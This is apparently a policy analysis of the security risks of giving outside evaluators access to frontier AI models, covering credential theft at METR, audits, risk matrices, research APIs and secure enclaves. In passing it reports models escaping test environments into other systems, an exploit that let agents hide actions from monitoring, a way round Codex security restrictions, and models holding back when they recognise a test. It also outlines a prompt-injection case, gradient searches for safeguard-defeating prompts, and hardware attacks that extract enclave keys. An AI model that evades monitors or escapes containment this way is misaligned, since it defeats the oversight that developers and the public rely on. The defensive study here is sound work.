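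An evaluator's systems can also expose the public to harm. Stan (2026), *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, counts four evaluations in which misconfigured test environments at Irregular let Anthropic's models reach the open internet.

### What a careful evaluator does every day

METR published a description of its confidentiality rules in February 2026, a few weeks before the theft of the key. The rules sort information into six levels, from public to "internally siloed", which only named people inside METR may see. The level appears at the start of document titles and chat channel names, so staff don't have to remember it.

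At the strictest level, only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model may know which developer made it, what it can do and when the tests take place, and only they can generate or read its answers. They call the model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", even in private conversations where everyone knows its real name. They also work on a secret copy of METR's analysis code, because a change to the shared copy might reveal something about the model.

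Many of the rules concern ordinary slips. METR warns its staff about:

- meeting titles that appear on the screen outside a conference room
- rooms with thin walls
- bets on public prediction markets about subjects on which they have inside knowledge
- telling someone that METR does not have access to a certain model

Denying some client relationships can reveal others by elimination. If an analyst says "no" when a journalist asks about two developers and "no comment" about a third, the journalist has probably learned that the third is a client. The analyst has to give the same answer every time, even when the true answer is no.

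New staff practise this in a one-to-one session with live mock questions. METR also logs slips and near misses and reviews each one. This takes little effort and reduces the leaks in conversation that no computer can detect, but it depends on people being willing to report themselves.

METR staff log in with hardware-backed keys, which a fake website can't capture the way it could a password. Most services accept only approved devices, and those devices run only approved programs. Staff can't share a document outside METR unless they first mark it for sharing, which would help prevent the open-folder mistake. A separate program checks that every request to a model is permitted. Alerts go to a more senior person if nobody resolves them within 12 hours.

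These measures are good, but most of them work only on METR's own equipment. The researcher in March had put the key on a personal server, where the list of approved programs and the approved-device rule didn't apply. An evaluator's written rules therefore need to state where credentials may go, and the evaluator needs a way to detect when one goes elsewhere. Keys that work only from the evaluator's own network would enforce those rules automatically. The attacker could still have asked the agent for the key, but couldn't have used it from outside that network.

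Secrecy inside the organisation also makes mistakes harder to catch. If only three researchers may read a model's transcripts, METR's other experts can't check their conclusions or notice a pattern that the three have missed. The restriction is probably still worthwhile for a short test of an unreleased model. Once the model is public, most of the reason for the restriction is gone, and the evaluator can let more colleagues read the transcripts.

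### What a SOC 2 report does and doesn't establish

Developers often ask a supplier for a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant examines how the supplier protects its systems. A Type 1 report covers the design of the protections on a single day. A Type 2 report also tests whether they worked over a period, usually several months.

METR's *System and Organization Controls Report* is a Type 1 report by the auditor Insight Assurance, which concluded that METR had described its evaluation platform fairly and had designed suitable controls as of 1 August 2025. The report is useful because an outsider has reviewed the design of these controls and found no major gaps, and because it gives a developer a detailed list of commitments to ask about.

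The opinion has limits, most of which are stated in the report. The auditors concluded that the controls would meet METR's commitments "if its controls operated effectively as of that date", but a Type 1 examination does not test whether they did. The auditors signed the report in December, more than four months after the date it describes. They did not examine Amazon's cloud service, which hosts the platform. They applied only the standard's security criteria, not its separate criteria for confidentiality.

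The report's scope matters most. It covers METR's main evaluation platform and excludes "developer sandboxes" and accounts outside that platform. The researcher's personal server in March 2026 was also outside the platform. A Type 2 report with the same scope would have been stronger evidence about the platform, but it would not have covered the server either. A developer should therefore read the list of exclusions before the auditor's opinion.

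Some of the commitments are also looser than a developer might want for an unreleased model. METR commits to removing a departing employee's access within three days and to reviewing everyone's permissions every quarter. At the rate of the March theft, someone could use about $86,000 of credits in three days. If the removal fails and nobody notices before the next review, the account could stay open for about 90 days. The report's commitments are minimums, and METR may well act faster for a sensitive project, but a developer can itself close the account on the day the person leaves.

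The report's software list also includes Slack, Google Workspace, Hugging Face and an OpenAI tool. Such a list is normal for a small organisation, but OpenAI competes with other developers whose models METR tests. Those developers should ask what the tool does and whether their transcripts pass through it.

### Which security level a small nonprofit could meet

RAND, an American research institute, proposed a more demanding standard in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. The report defines five security levels by the strongest attacker that a system can probably keep away from the weights. The budgets below are RAND's rough figures for a single operation.

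| Level | Attacker the system should stop | Attacker's resources |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and malicious insiders | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hacking agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
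| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Many organisations reach SL1 with up-to-date software, strong passwords and basic staff training. RAND's advice for the higher levels includes keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems, reducing the number of people who can access them, and running a programme to detect disloyal insiders. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 out of reach and thought developers would need help from national security agencies to achieve it.

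A well-run nonprofit with 30 staff could probably meet SL2 for its most sensitive systems. METR's hardware keys, approved devices and separate projects suit that level, and some of its measures against insiders belong to the next level. But the March attacker seems to have been the kind of opportunist that SL2 is meant to stop, and still succeeded against a server at the edge of METR's work. The May campaign was more determined, and METR was partly lucky that the hackers missed the bug. RAND did not rate evaluators, so this estimate rests mostly on METR's description of its defences and on these two incidents.

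SL3 would be very hard for a small nonprofit that runs its own systems, and SL4 is unrealistic. To meet SL3, it would have to hold off ten experts for months while also watching its own staff, and a single security lead can't do that around the clock. More money would help, but in a small team the same few people often build, run and check the systems, so a dishonest team member is difficult to catch.

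RAND's budgets may also be out of date. METR's attackers in May used AI agents heavily to look for weaknesses. If agents let one person do the work of several, a criminal with $10,000 can now attempt attacks that used to need a larger team, and a system that met SL2 in 2024 may need improvements to meet it now.

None of this disqualifies small evaluators, because RAND's levels concern the protection of weights. If a developer at SL3 gives a copy of its weights to an evaluator at SL2, that copy has only SL2 protection, and a thief will attack the evaluator. If the weights stay on the developer's servers, the evaluator's weaker security puts its login, transcripts and documents at risk. Those are serious losses, but the developer can cut off the login and choose how many documents to send. Matching an evaluator's access to its security makes more sense than demanding SL4 from everyone, because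 only governments and very large companies could then evaluate models.

### Issuing, monitoring and revoking credentials

The incidents at METR and in the Mythos case suggest a fairly simple procedure. Developers should run most of it, because they control the servers and can act even when the evaluator hasn't noticed a problem.

Before the work starts, the developer should:

1. Get a list of every person who will use the access, including anyone employed by a subcontractor, and give each of them a separate account.
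2. List the models, settings and documents that each account may use, and refuse everything else by default.
3. Tie the credentials to approved devices or to the evaluator's network, so that a copied key doesn't work elsewhere.
4. Set an expiry date, a daily spending limit and a limit on requests, even if the access is free.
5. Agree on one contact at each organisation who can stop the work at any hour.

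Underhill also recommends "just-in-time" access, which opens an account only when someone needs it. A developer might let each login last for eight hours. This limit slows the evaluator down and can interrupt overnight tests, so automated tests need a separate key that can start only the agreed test. Someone who steals that key can waste money by running the test but can't use it to explore the system.

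Spending limits are good at catching thieves who spend heavily. Suppose a test should cost $5,000 a day and the developer sets the limit at $10,000. If a thief steadily spent another $28,600 a day while the test ran, the total would reach the limit in about seven hours. With such a limit, METR would have heard about the March theft on its first day. The limit has to match the agreed plan. If the evaluator sometimes needs $50,000 for one large run, it should announce the run in advance, because a limit high enough to allow that run every day would have let the March theft continue.

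A careful thief will keep usage below any limit. A criminal may need only 50 answers from a helpful-only model, and the people who reportedly used Mythos tried to make their use look ordinary. To catch such misuse, the developer can compare its own log with the evaluator's. SC Media advises evaluators to keep a dated record of every run, including the version of the test environment, the network rules and the model's settings. The record is meant to let customers find out later whether a faulty environment affected their tests, but the developer can also use it to detect a stolen login. If the developer's log shows 10,400 runs and the evaluator's shows 10,000, they need to find out where the other 400 came from.

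The comparison works only if the evaluator keeps its record somewhere the thief can't edit. It also doesn't catch an analyst who hides misuse inside genuine runs. To catch that, a second person at the evaluator should read a sample of the prompts, preferably someone who didn't write them.

When the work ends, or as soon as anyone suspects a theft, the developer should close the accounts first and investigate afterwards. It needs to cancel all of the following:

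- passwords and API keys
- sessions that are already open, since some systems let these continue after a password change
- login keys that anyone has added to a server
- shared folders, chat channels and code repositories
- company laptops and building passes, if the evaluator worked on site

The third item is easy to overlook. METR's attacker had added a login key to the researcher's server, so replacing only the stolen API key would have let the attacker get back in and look for the new one. METR prevented this by stopping the whole server. It also kept a copy for investigators. Wiping the server immediately would have destroyed the evidence of what the attacker did.

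The developer should then try an old key and check that the server rejects it. It should repeat the test from outside its own network and for each model, because a service that the team forgot may still accept the key. It should also ask the evaluator to confirm that its subcontractors have closed their accounts, and check the answer against its own list of names.

Some signs suggest that revocation has failed or that someone made a second way in:

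- a successful request from the evaluator's account after the end date
- spending on the project after the last planned test
- a new key or user that appeared shortly before the accounts closed
- an open session that is older than the cut-off
- rate-limit errors that nobody on the evaluation team can explain
- people on public forums describing an unreleased model's behaviour accurately

The developer should treat any successful request after the end date as a theft until someone shows otherwise, even though it may turn out to be a test that an analyst forgot to stop. Repeated failed attempts with an old key are less alarming because the server is refusing it. But a person or program still has a copy of the key, and whoever copied it may also have copied the transcripts stored beside it.

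## Comparing leakage with the other threats

Someone who copies an evaluator's key might read confidential transcripts, work out part of the model or get help with a cyberattack. A developer with limited time and money has to decide which threats to guard against first. The most detailed public attempt to compare them is a matrix of access and risk that Hurel and colleagues published in May 2026 for RUSI, the British defence institute.

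### How the RUSI matrix works

The team held three online workshops between October and December 2025 and consulted experts individually. In all, 39 people took part, including AI engineers, evaluators, cybersecurity specialists and policy experts, some from leading AI developers. Participants and other specialists reviewed drafts early in 2026. Google supported the project, although the paper's views are not necessarily Google's. The matrix covers access to closed models by evaluation companies and independent researchers, but not openly published models or access by government regulators.

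The matrix has seven categories of risk and one outcome, and they don't match the usual names for the threats exactly:

- Model theft includes both copying the weights and distillation.
- Capability reconstruction means learning enough about the training process to build a similar model.
- Model manipulation is tampering, including poisoned data and backdoors.
- Jailbreaks get round the safeguards without changing the model.
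- Accidental exposure covers only leaks that nobody intended.
- Credential compromise and access persistence (access that continues after the work ends) are ways in, which can lead to any of the other harms.
- Weaponisation, the outcome, means using the model to do harm in the real world.

A high rating means the access is a primary mechanism for the threat and an attack would be much harder without it. Medium means the access helps meaningfully but isn't the main mechanism. Low means it contributes only indirectly or to a limited extent. The ratings below cover the five types of access that evaluators ask for most often, with a dash where the matrix has no rating.

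| Risk | Queries | Reading internals | Writing to internals | Training data | Evaluation data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Medium | High | Medium | – | – |
| Capability reconstruction | Low | Medium | – | High | Medium |
| Model manipulation | – | – | High | Medium | Low |
| Jailbreaks | High | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Weaponisation | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
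| Accidental exposure | Low | High | Medium | High | High |
| Credential compromise | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Access persistence | Medium | – | High | – | – |

Accidental exposure is the only risk in this table with three high ratings, but it is just one form of leakage. If an analyst deliberately passed on a training recipe, that would come under capability reconstruction, and deliberately posting the weights online would come under model theft. All three rows are therefore relevant to a developer worried about leakage.

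The low rating for accidental exposure through queries looks doubtful, because queries in this matrix include access to logits and raw reasoning. METR's faulty public database contained sensitive transcripts of a kind that an evaluator can collect with queries alone, so a medium rating would fit that incident better.

### Whether write access is the riskiest kind

Hurel and colleagues conclude that write access to a model's internals carries the highest risk. Write access has four high ratings in the matrix, and no other type of access has more than two. If low counts as 1, medium as 2 and high as 3, write access scores 18, access to the computing infrastructure 16 and reading internals 14. These totals are only a rough check, since there is no reason to think a high rating is exactly three times as bad as a low one.

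The same check doesn't support their conclusion that queries and evaluation data are the safest kinds of access. Those score 13 and 11, while access to system settings, such as the system prompt, scores 9 and has no high ratings.

The finding about write access also depends on the assumption that the outsider changes the version customers use. The explanation given for manipulation, that the change is persistent and "all subsequent users are affected", is true in that case. If the outsider changes a separate copy that the developer later deletes, only the people who test that copy are affected.

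Using a separate copy removes most of the reason for two of the four high ratings. Manipulation matters much less because a backdoor in the copy reaches no customers, and access persistence matters less because nothing is left to modify once the developer deletes the copy. Changing both ratings to low reduces the score for write access from 18 to 14, the same as for reading internals and lower than for computing infrastructure.

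The ratings for jailbreaks and weaponisation stay high, because an altered copy may still answer dangerous requests. But fine-tuning adds little to these two risks if the evaluator already has a helpful-only version of the model, unless it teaches the copy new skills. The finding therefore holds for write access to a release version or a shared training system, but not for fine-tuning that the developer has isolated properly. The original risk could return if the isolation fails, for example because a single checkpoint is saved in the wrong folder.

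Charnock and colleagues attach the most significant security risks to white-box access, because activations and gradients make a model easier to reverse engineer, and they put ordinary fine-tuning one level lower. The papers disagree mostly because they emphasise different harms. A developer has reason to worry most about activations and gradients if it fears losing its technology to a rival, and about write access if it fears releasing a sabotaged model.

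### What the ratings leave out

The ratings describe how much a type of access helps an attack, not how often the attack happens or how much damage it does. High ratings for the accidental exposure of test results and for weaponisation therefore don't imply equal harm. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and open to change, and want them refined with data from real evaluations.

Nobody has that data yet. No comprehensive system exists for reporting incidents publicly, and calculating a rate would also require counting the evaluations in which nothing went wrong. RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance*, a summary of an event in May, describes telling existing threats from potential ones as one of the main difficulties.

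Many of the examples behind the matrix don't involve evaluators. The example of manipulation is WormGPT, a criminal chatbot whose maker fine-tuned an openly published model. For jailbreaks, the paper describes EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an email with hidden instructions extract private data. For credential compromise, it describes thieves who stole login tokens from a sales chatbot called Drift and used them to reach companies' customer data. These cases show that the attacks are possible, but they give little evidence of how likely an evaluator is to cause one. The LLaMA leak is closer to the evaluator case because Meta had chosen to share the model with outside researchers. The open folder at Anthropic's data contractor is also closer, because an outside company working for the developer made the mistake.

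The matrix also largely leaves out harm that a model does without a human attacker. Such harm is no longer a remote possibility. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that models from both companies got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems.

*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) rates threats to remote evaluations on two scales from 1 to 5, one for the capacity an attacker needs and the other for how much the threat depends on someone wanting it to happen. These ratings help somewhat in judging how likely each threat is.

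| Scenario | Capacity | Intent |
|---|---|---|
| Someone posts an API key in public by accident | 1 | 1 |
| A shared test environment exposes evaluation data | 2 | 2 |
| An evaluator stores credentials carelessly | 3 | 2 |
| Someone sends systematic queries to copy or reverse engineer the model | 1 | 3 |
| Attackers trick an evaluator into revealing a password | 2 | 4 |
| A hostile contractor leaks information or disrupts the work | 1 | 5 |
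| Well-resourced attackers reverse engineer the architecture or training data | 4 | 5 |
| A state steals the weights | 5 | 5 |

Threats near the top should be more common, because every organisation makes mistakes and few people have both the skill and the wish to steal a model. This is an inference from the scales, which don't count incidents. It could be wrong for a very valuable model, since a capable state may attack the same developer repeatedly. Reverse engineering appears twice because some versions, such as finding a model's width from its logits, are easy and cost little money.

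### Raw reasoning and logits through an API

The best way to compare the threats is to apply them to a particular request. The next three requests each have a table ranking the threats, based on judgement rather than measurement. A rank of 1 means most likely, most harmful if it happens, hardest for the developer to undo or hardest to notice, and 5 means the opposite. In all three requests, the weights stay on the developer's servers.

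Suppose an evaluation firm asks for a month of raw reasoning and full logits from a model that is already on sale. The firm's analysts would work from their own offices, and the model's usual safeguards would stay on. Developers have agreed to more than this before. In early 2026, four of them gave METR raw reasoning from internal models, along with unpublished information about how they used and monitored AI themselves.

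| Threat | Likelihood | Harm to the business | Harm to the public | Hard to undo | Hard to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage | 1 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Weight theft | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Reverse engineering | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Tampering | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Misuse | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |

Leakage is the most likely threat because the transcripts sit on the firm's own computers, where one careless setting can expose them. The developer can't see those computers, so it may never learn of a leak. Misuse is the next most likely, since it takes only a stolen key, as METR learned in March. With the safeguards on, though, the thief gets little that a paying customer doesn't have, and the developer can stop the misuse by cancelling the key.

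Reverse engineering takes more skill than leaking, and it requires a motive. It would hurt the developer more than a typical leak, because a rival could train its own model on the raw reasoning, and that training could not be undone. Leaked transcripts that contain working jailbreaks are a greater danger to the public than reverse engineering is.

Weight theft and tampering would do the most damage, but this access makes neither much easier. A thief would still have to break into the developer's servers, and an outsider with read-only access has no permission to change anything. When considering the request, the developer should therefore think mainly about leakage and reverse engineering.

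That order assumes that the safeguards are on. If the developer supplied the helpful-only version, misuse would become the main worry, because it would rise from last to third for public harm and still be the second most likely threat. The ranking of reverse engineering depends on access to the logits. If the interface only scored texts that the firm supplied, distillation would be the main practical route left.

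### Reading training records on site

Suppose two evaluators spend three weeks in the developer's office. They read descriptions of the training data, the training recipe and the logs. They use company laptops that stay in the building, and they have no login to the model.

METR and Redwood Research tried a similar arrangement at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Each sent one researcher, who could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied them, and the devices never left the premises. The assessors OpenAI chose in November can get deeper records, since its plans for Apollo Research, which thezvi quotes, include relevant training data and records of interventions during training.

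| Threat | Likelihood | Harm to the business | Harm to the public | Hard to undo | Hard to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Weight theft | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Reverse engineering | 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Tampering | 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Misuse | 5 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

Leakage is both the most likely of these threats and the worst for the business. Evaluators leave each day knowing what they have read, even though the laptops stay in the building. A good training recipe may also be worth more to a rival than one set of weights. This judgement is consistent with the RUSI matrix, which gives high ratings to both accidental exposure and capability reconstruction through training data.

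The developer's own staff may also say too much. According to thezvi, OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety. An evaluator who interviews engineers may likewise hear things the developer never agreed to share.

Reverse engineering in this case means combining details that look harmless separately. A common rule of thumb for a model that uses all its parameters on every token is

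training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

If a log shows that training took 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and another document gives the training data as 10 trillion tokens, the model has about 10<sup>25</sup> ÷ 10<sup>13</sup>, or a trillion, parameters. Evaluators could work this out even if the developer had removed the model's size from every document, and no log would record that they had done so.

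Tampering is possible even though the evaluators can't write to anything. Someone who learns which websites a developer collects text from could plant poisoned pages there. The attack would be slow, and the developer might filter the pages out, but a backdoor planted this way could reach every customer.

Leakage ranks only fourth for the public because a training recipe doesn't help most criminals. This would change if the records described weaknesses that the developer hadn't fixed, since a leak about one of those could matter more to the public than a leak of anything else the developer holds. The researchers from METR and Redwood found an exploit that AI agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. They also found a possible way for OpenAI's Codex agents to get around security restrictions and act with their users' full permissions. OpenAI said it had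 fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, although the researchers hadn't verified the fixes.

### Fine-tuning an unreleased model

OpenAI has let outside teams test early checkpoints since GPT-4, according to OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing*, and the tests of GPT-5 included offensive hacking. Suppose an evaluator wants to go further and fine-tune an unreleased model that is better at hacking than any model on sale. The evaluator sends training examples to the developer, which uses them to train a separate copy of the model. The evaluator then queries that copy from its own office for a month.

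| Threat | Likelihood | Harm to the business | Harm to the public | Hard to undo | Hard to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage | 1 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Weight theft | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Reverse engineering | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Tampering | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Misuse | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 3 |

Leakage is again the most likely threat, but most of what could leak loses its value at launch or once the developer fixes the weaknesses the evaluator found.

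Misuse deserves the most attention of these threats, although it doesn't rank first in any column. An evaluator's login is fairly likely to be stolen, and it would give a criminal hacking help that nobody can buy. The misuse would also be hard to spot, because the evaluator's genuine tests consist of dangerous requests. The developer can close the account, but it can't undo an attack the thief has already carried out with the model's help.

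Tampering is less likely while the copy is separate, and accidents are a more likely cause than malice. A mix-up with the release files or training data could still affect every customer. A hidden backdoor would be the hardest of these problems to notice.

If the copy were not really separate, tampering would become a greater threat than misuse, and the RUSI finding about write access would apply in full. Misuse would also matter much less if a model equally good at hacking went on sale to the public with weak safeguards, because a criminal would no longer need the evaluator's login. A developer should therefore repeat the comparison when the market changes, even if the terms of the access stay the same.

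### When the business and the public have different priorities

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports, citing people familiar with the negotiations, that AI developers worry evaluators working inside their offices could take proprietary information to rivals. That worry is reasonable for the on-site request, because leakage is the most likely threat and the one that would harm the business most. The public has less at stake. If a rival copies a company's training method, that company loses money, but customers may benefit from the competition. The public would lose more if the method went to a state or company that used it to build a dangerous model with few safeguards.

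For misuse, the difference is usually reversed. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *How Does Access Impact Risk?*, the risk of fraud, damage to critical infrastructure and other malicious use rises as people get deeper access to a model. The study covers access to AI models in general, and an evaluator is a known organisation with few staff. Its conclusion therefore applies more directly to a thief with the evaluator's login, who gets the same depth of access without being vetted.

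A simple calculation shows how the two viewpoints can reverse a ranking. The extra harm to expect from granting access is

added probability × harm if it happens.

When comparing these threats, only the probability added by granting access matters, because hackers may try to steal the weights whether or not an evaluator has access. Suppose a request adds a 5% chance that a training recipe leaks and a 0.01% chance that someone steals the weights. The numbers below are invented, and the units of harm are not comparable between the two rows.

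| Viewpoint | Harm from a leaked recipe | Harm from stolen weights | Expected harm: leak | Expected harm: theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's business | 10 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| The public | 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.005 | 0.1 |

The leak is 500 times as likely as the theft, so the theft is the bigger concern if it would be more than 500 times as harmful. Using the same probabilities for both, the developer should worry five times as much about the leak, while the public should worry 20 times as much about the theft.

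The two kinds of harm can be hard to separate. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what developers consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. For example, a developer might train a model to produce certain kinds of reasoning text and treat that fact as a trade secret. An evaluator needs to know about the training because it could hide signs of deception in the text. Withholding this information protects the business from a leak but may leave the public with a worse evaluation.

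## Choosing where and how the access is given

A developer can often let an evaluator work with sensitive material without letting them take it away, which is less restrictive than withholding it. How well this protects the material depends on where the evaluator works and who controls the machine.

With a research API, the outside party sends its analyses to the developer's servers and gets back only the results. A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer that even the machine's operator isn't meant to be able to read, so both sides can put secrets into it. The developer can also hand over a copy of the weights, or supervise evaluators in its own building.

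| Arrangement | What the outside party can do | What it blocks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research API | Run approved analyses of activations, gradients and altered copies | Wholesale copying of weights; changes to the release version | Stolen logins; leaked results; reverse engineering from those results |
| Secure enclave | Run agreed code on the model with secret test questions | Each side reading the other's files; secret changes to the software | Attacks by whoever holds the machine; software flaws; leaks through approved results |
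| Transfer of weights | Anything, without the developer watching | Changes to the release version | Weight theft, misuse and reverse engineering, with no way to recall the copy |
| Supervised work on site | Read records and code, question staff, use internal tools | Copied files; logins stolen from the evaluator's office | Remembered secrets; careless remarks by staff |

### Running white-box tests without the weights

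Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model recognises when it is in a test. The evaluator sends the research API 1,000 transcripts of tests, 1,000 ordinary conversations and a short program. The server runs the model on each transcript, and the program reads the list of activations h that leaves one block of the model at the last token. It then calculates

v = (average h in tests) − (average h in ordinary conversations).

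For a new transcript, the program multiplies each number in h by the matching number in v and adds up the products. The total, written v · h, is high when the model's internal state resembles its state during tests. The server deletes the activations and returns one score per transcript.

The evaluator can also change the activations while the model is running. The formula

h′ = h − (v · h ÷ v · v) × v

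removes the part of h that points along v, and the model carries on from h′. If it then does much better at hacking tasks, it may have been holding back because it recognised the test. The evaluator has to choose the ordinary conversations carefully, though. If all the tests are about hacking and none of the conversations are, v may only measure whether the subject is hacking.

Gradients can stay on the server too. A program can use them there to search for a prompt that defeats the safeguards, then send out only that prompt. The adapter from a fine-tuning job can also stay on the server, and the evaluator can query the altered model. This gives the evaluator the de facto white-box access that Casper and colleagues describe without releasing the weights.

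Tlaie and Farrell point to two existing tools for this kind of work. NNsight is a programming library for examining and changing a model's internals, and the National Deep Inference Fabric is a service that runs such programs on models it hosts. Researchers mainly use both to study openly published models, whose weights are already public. A similar service for closed models would have to protect the weights from theft.

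### Why no fixed list of functions is enough

The safest research API offers only a few fixed functions, such as "score these activations" or "train an adapter on this data". Engineers can check each function once, and evaluators can then use it without waiting. But researchers keep inventing methods that such an API may not support. The techniques that Tlaie and Farrell list include sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into simpler features, and transcoders, which do something similar for the calculations between activations. An API designed for language models in 2022 would probably have supported neither.

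A developer could instead permit elementary operations and let evaluators combine them freely, since nearly every method comes down to additions and multiplications. But a thief needs the same operations. For example, the formula M = Y × X<sup>−1</sup>, which recovers a layer's weights from recorded activations, uses one multiplication and one matrix inversion, both common in legitimate statistical work. Approving only harmless operations therefore can't guarantee that a program is safe, because the danger depends on how the program combines them and what it sends out.

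The practical compromise is to offer a menu for routine work, have people review new code, and limit exported data in every case. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a 2023 project in which outside researchers studied the video platform Dailymotion through this kind of code review. The company gave them mock data for writing their code, reviewed the code, and then ran it on the real records. Without seeing those records, the researchers found that the site's recommendations did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos.

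That project had one planned question, but research on a model's internals usually proceeds by trial and error, and review slows each trial. If a study needs 15 rounds of new code and each review takes a business day, the evaluator spends 15 of the standard 20 business days waiting.

Reviewing the evaluator's code also shows the developer what the evaluator is looking for. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) criticises one proposed research API because the model's owner would have to see and approve all the audit code. If the test questions also pass through the developer's servers, they may end up in the next model's training data, even by accident. An evaluator with a valuable secret test therefore has a reason to prefer an enclave.

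### How a secure enclave handles two sets of secrets

Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, set out a method in which the developer can't read the questions and the evaluator can't read the weights. In outline, it works like this:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree on the software that will run in the enclave, and each finds out what hash that software should have.
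2. One of them rents a machine and starts the enclave. The chip creates a new key and encrypts everything the enclave keeps in memory. Each layer of software records the hash of the next layer before starting it.
3. Each party sends the enclave a random number. The chip returns a signed report with the hashes, the random number and a public key for sending encrypted data to this enclave. This exchange is called remote attestation.
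4. Each party checks the report before sending anything secret.
5. The developer sends the weights and the evaluator sends the test questions, both encrypted so that only the enclave can read them.
6. Both parties approve the code. The enclave runs it and releases the agreed results to one or both of them, then shuts down and destroys the memory key.

The check in step 4 has three parts, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026). The signature must trace back to the chip's manufacturer, the hash must match the approved software, and the random number must be the one the party has just sent. Without the random number, a dishonest host could replay an old report from a machine that has since changed.

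A matching hash means little unless people know what software it belongs to. Trask and colleagues therefore want every layer built from public source code, so that anyone who repeats the build gets the same file and hash. The software must also give administrators no way to log in and programs no way to send data out, because an enclave can run a program that leaks everything and still produce a correct attestation.

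Some of the code may be secret. The method lets each party hide parts of its code if the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. Approving functions for this list is easier than approving them for a research API, because the list only has to prevent the hidden code from communicating. The parties still have to make sure the agreed results don't contain anything they shouldn't.

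### What the enclave pilots tested

In 2024 the nonprofit OpenMined ran a trial with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute. The enclave held GPT-2, a small, publicly available model, and five rows from a public set of biology questions. Once both were inside, the evaluation took less than two hours, according to Beers and Toner. Anthropic could read the evaluation code, and *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* notes that the evaluator could see the model's architecture. Because nothing in the trial was really secret, it tested how two organisations could share control of an evaluation more than how well the enclave protected secrets.

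The 2026 pilot used material that both sides wanted to protect. Google supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of its smaller closed models. AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, and MLCommons, which makes benchmarks, supplied test prompts that no model had processed. The prompts covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. AVERI's staff encrypted the prompts, decrypted the answers and graded them. In a second test, Singapore's AI safety institute used its own private prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

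Both tests were black-box evaluations with secret questions. An enclave can also run white-box analyses, but using one doesn't by itself give a test deeper access to the model.

The pilot did not achieve everything in the method. Gemini's code used Google's own functions, and replacing them with open ones would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI knowingly accepted that it couldn't inspect all of the code or check it against a list. Nobody outside Google could rebuild the enclave's operating system and get the same file, because the process uses private signing keys. The pilot also relied on Google's services to sign and verify the attestation report. Because Google owned the model, ran the cloud and helped to verify the enclave, AVERI had to trust it to some extent not to look at the prompts.

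The paper, half of whose authors work at Google, acknowledges these gaps. It puts the extra computing time at less than 5%, a figure taken from a 2023 Nvidia article rather than measured in the pilot. It identifies legal agreements and code review, rather than the hardware, as the main bottleneck. Charnock and colleagues add that the 2024 method required all parties to be online at the same time.

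The other obstacle is model size. The pilot ran on a single Nvidia H100 chip with 80 GB of memory, while a model with a trillion parameters at 16 bits needs about 25 of those chips. Trask and colleagues plan to join many protected chips with encrypted connections, but they have not yet tested this on a leading model.

In February 2025, Beers and Toner wrote that the foundational research problems were solved and that the largest models would need only significant engineering work. That now looks too optimistic, because later that year researchers found serious weaknesses in the hardware.

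### Why the owner of the building matters

Three attacks published in autumn 2025 broke enclaves using a small circuit board, called an interposer, fitted between the computer's memory and the rest of the machine. Battering RAM, by a team including researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium, used parts costing about $50 to redirect encrypted data while the computer was running. WireTap and TEE.fail, both by teams including researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, recorded the encrypted data as it passed, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. Battering RAM and WireTap worked on DDR4 memory, and TEE.fail worked on the newer DDR5.

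The recordings were useful because these chips encrypt memory in a repetitive way. The same value at the same address always produces the same encrypted text, so an attacker can learn to recognise values without decrypting them. When the chip signs an attestation report, it uses a secret key d and a one-time random number k. One part of the signature is

s = k<sup>−1</sup> × (m + r × d),

where m is the hash of the report and r is another published number. (The calculation keeps only the remainder after dividing by a fixed large number.) An attacker who learns k from the recorded memory traffic can rearrange the formula to get the secret key:

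d = (s × k − m) × r<sup>−1</sup>.

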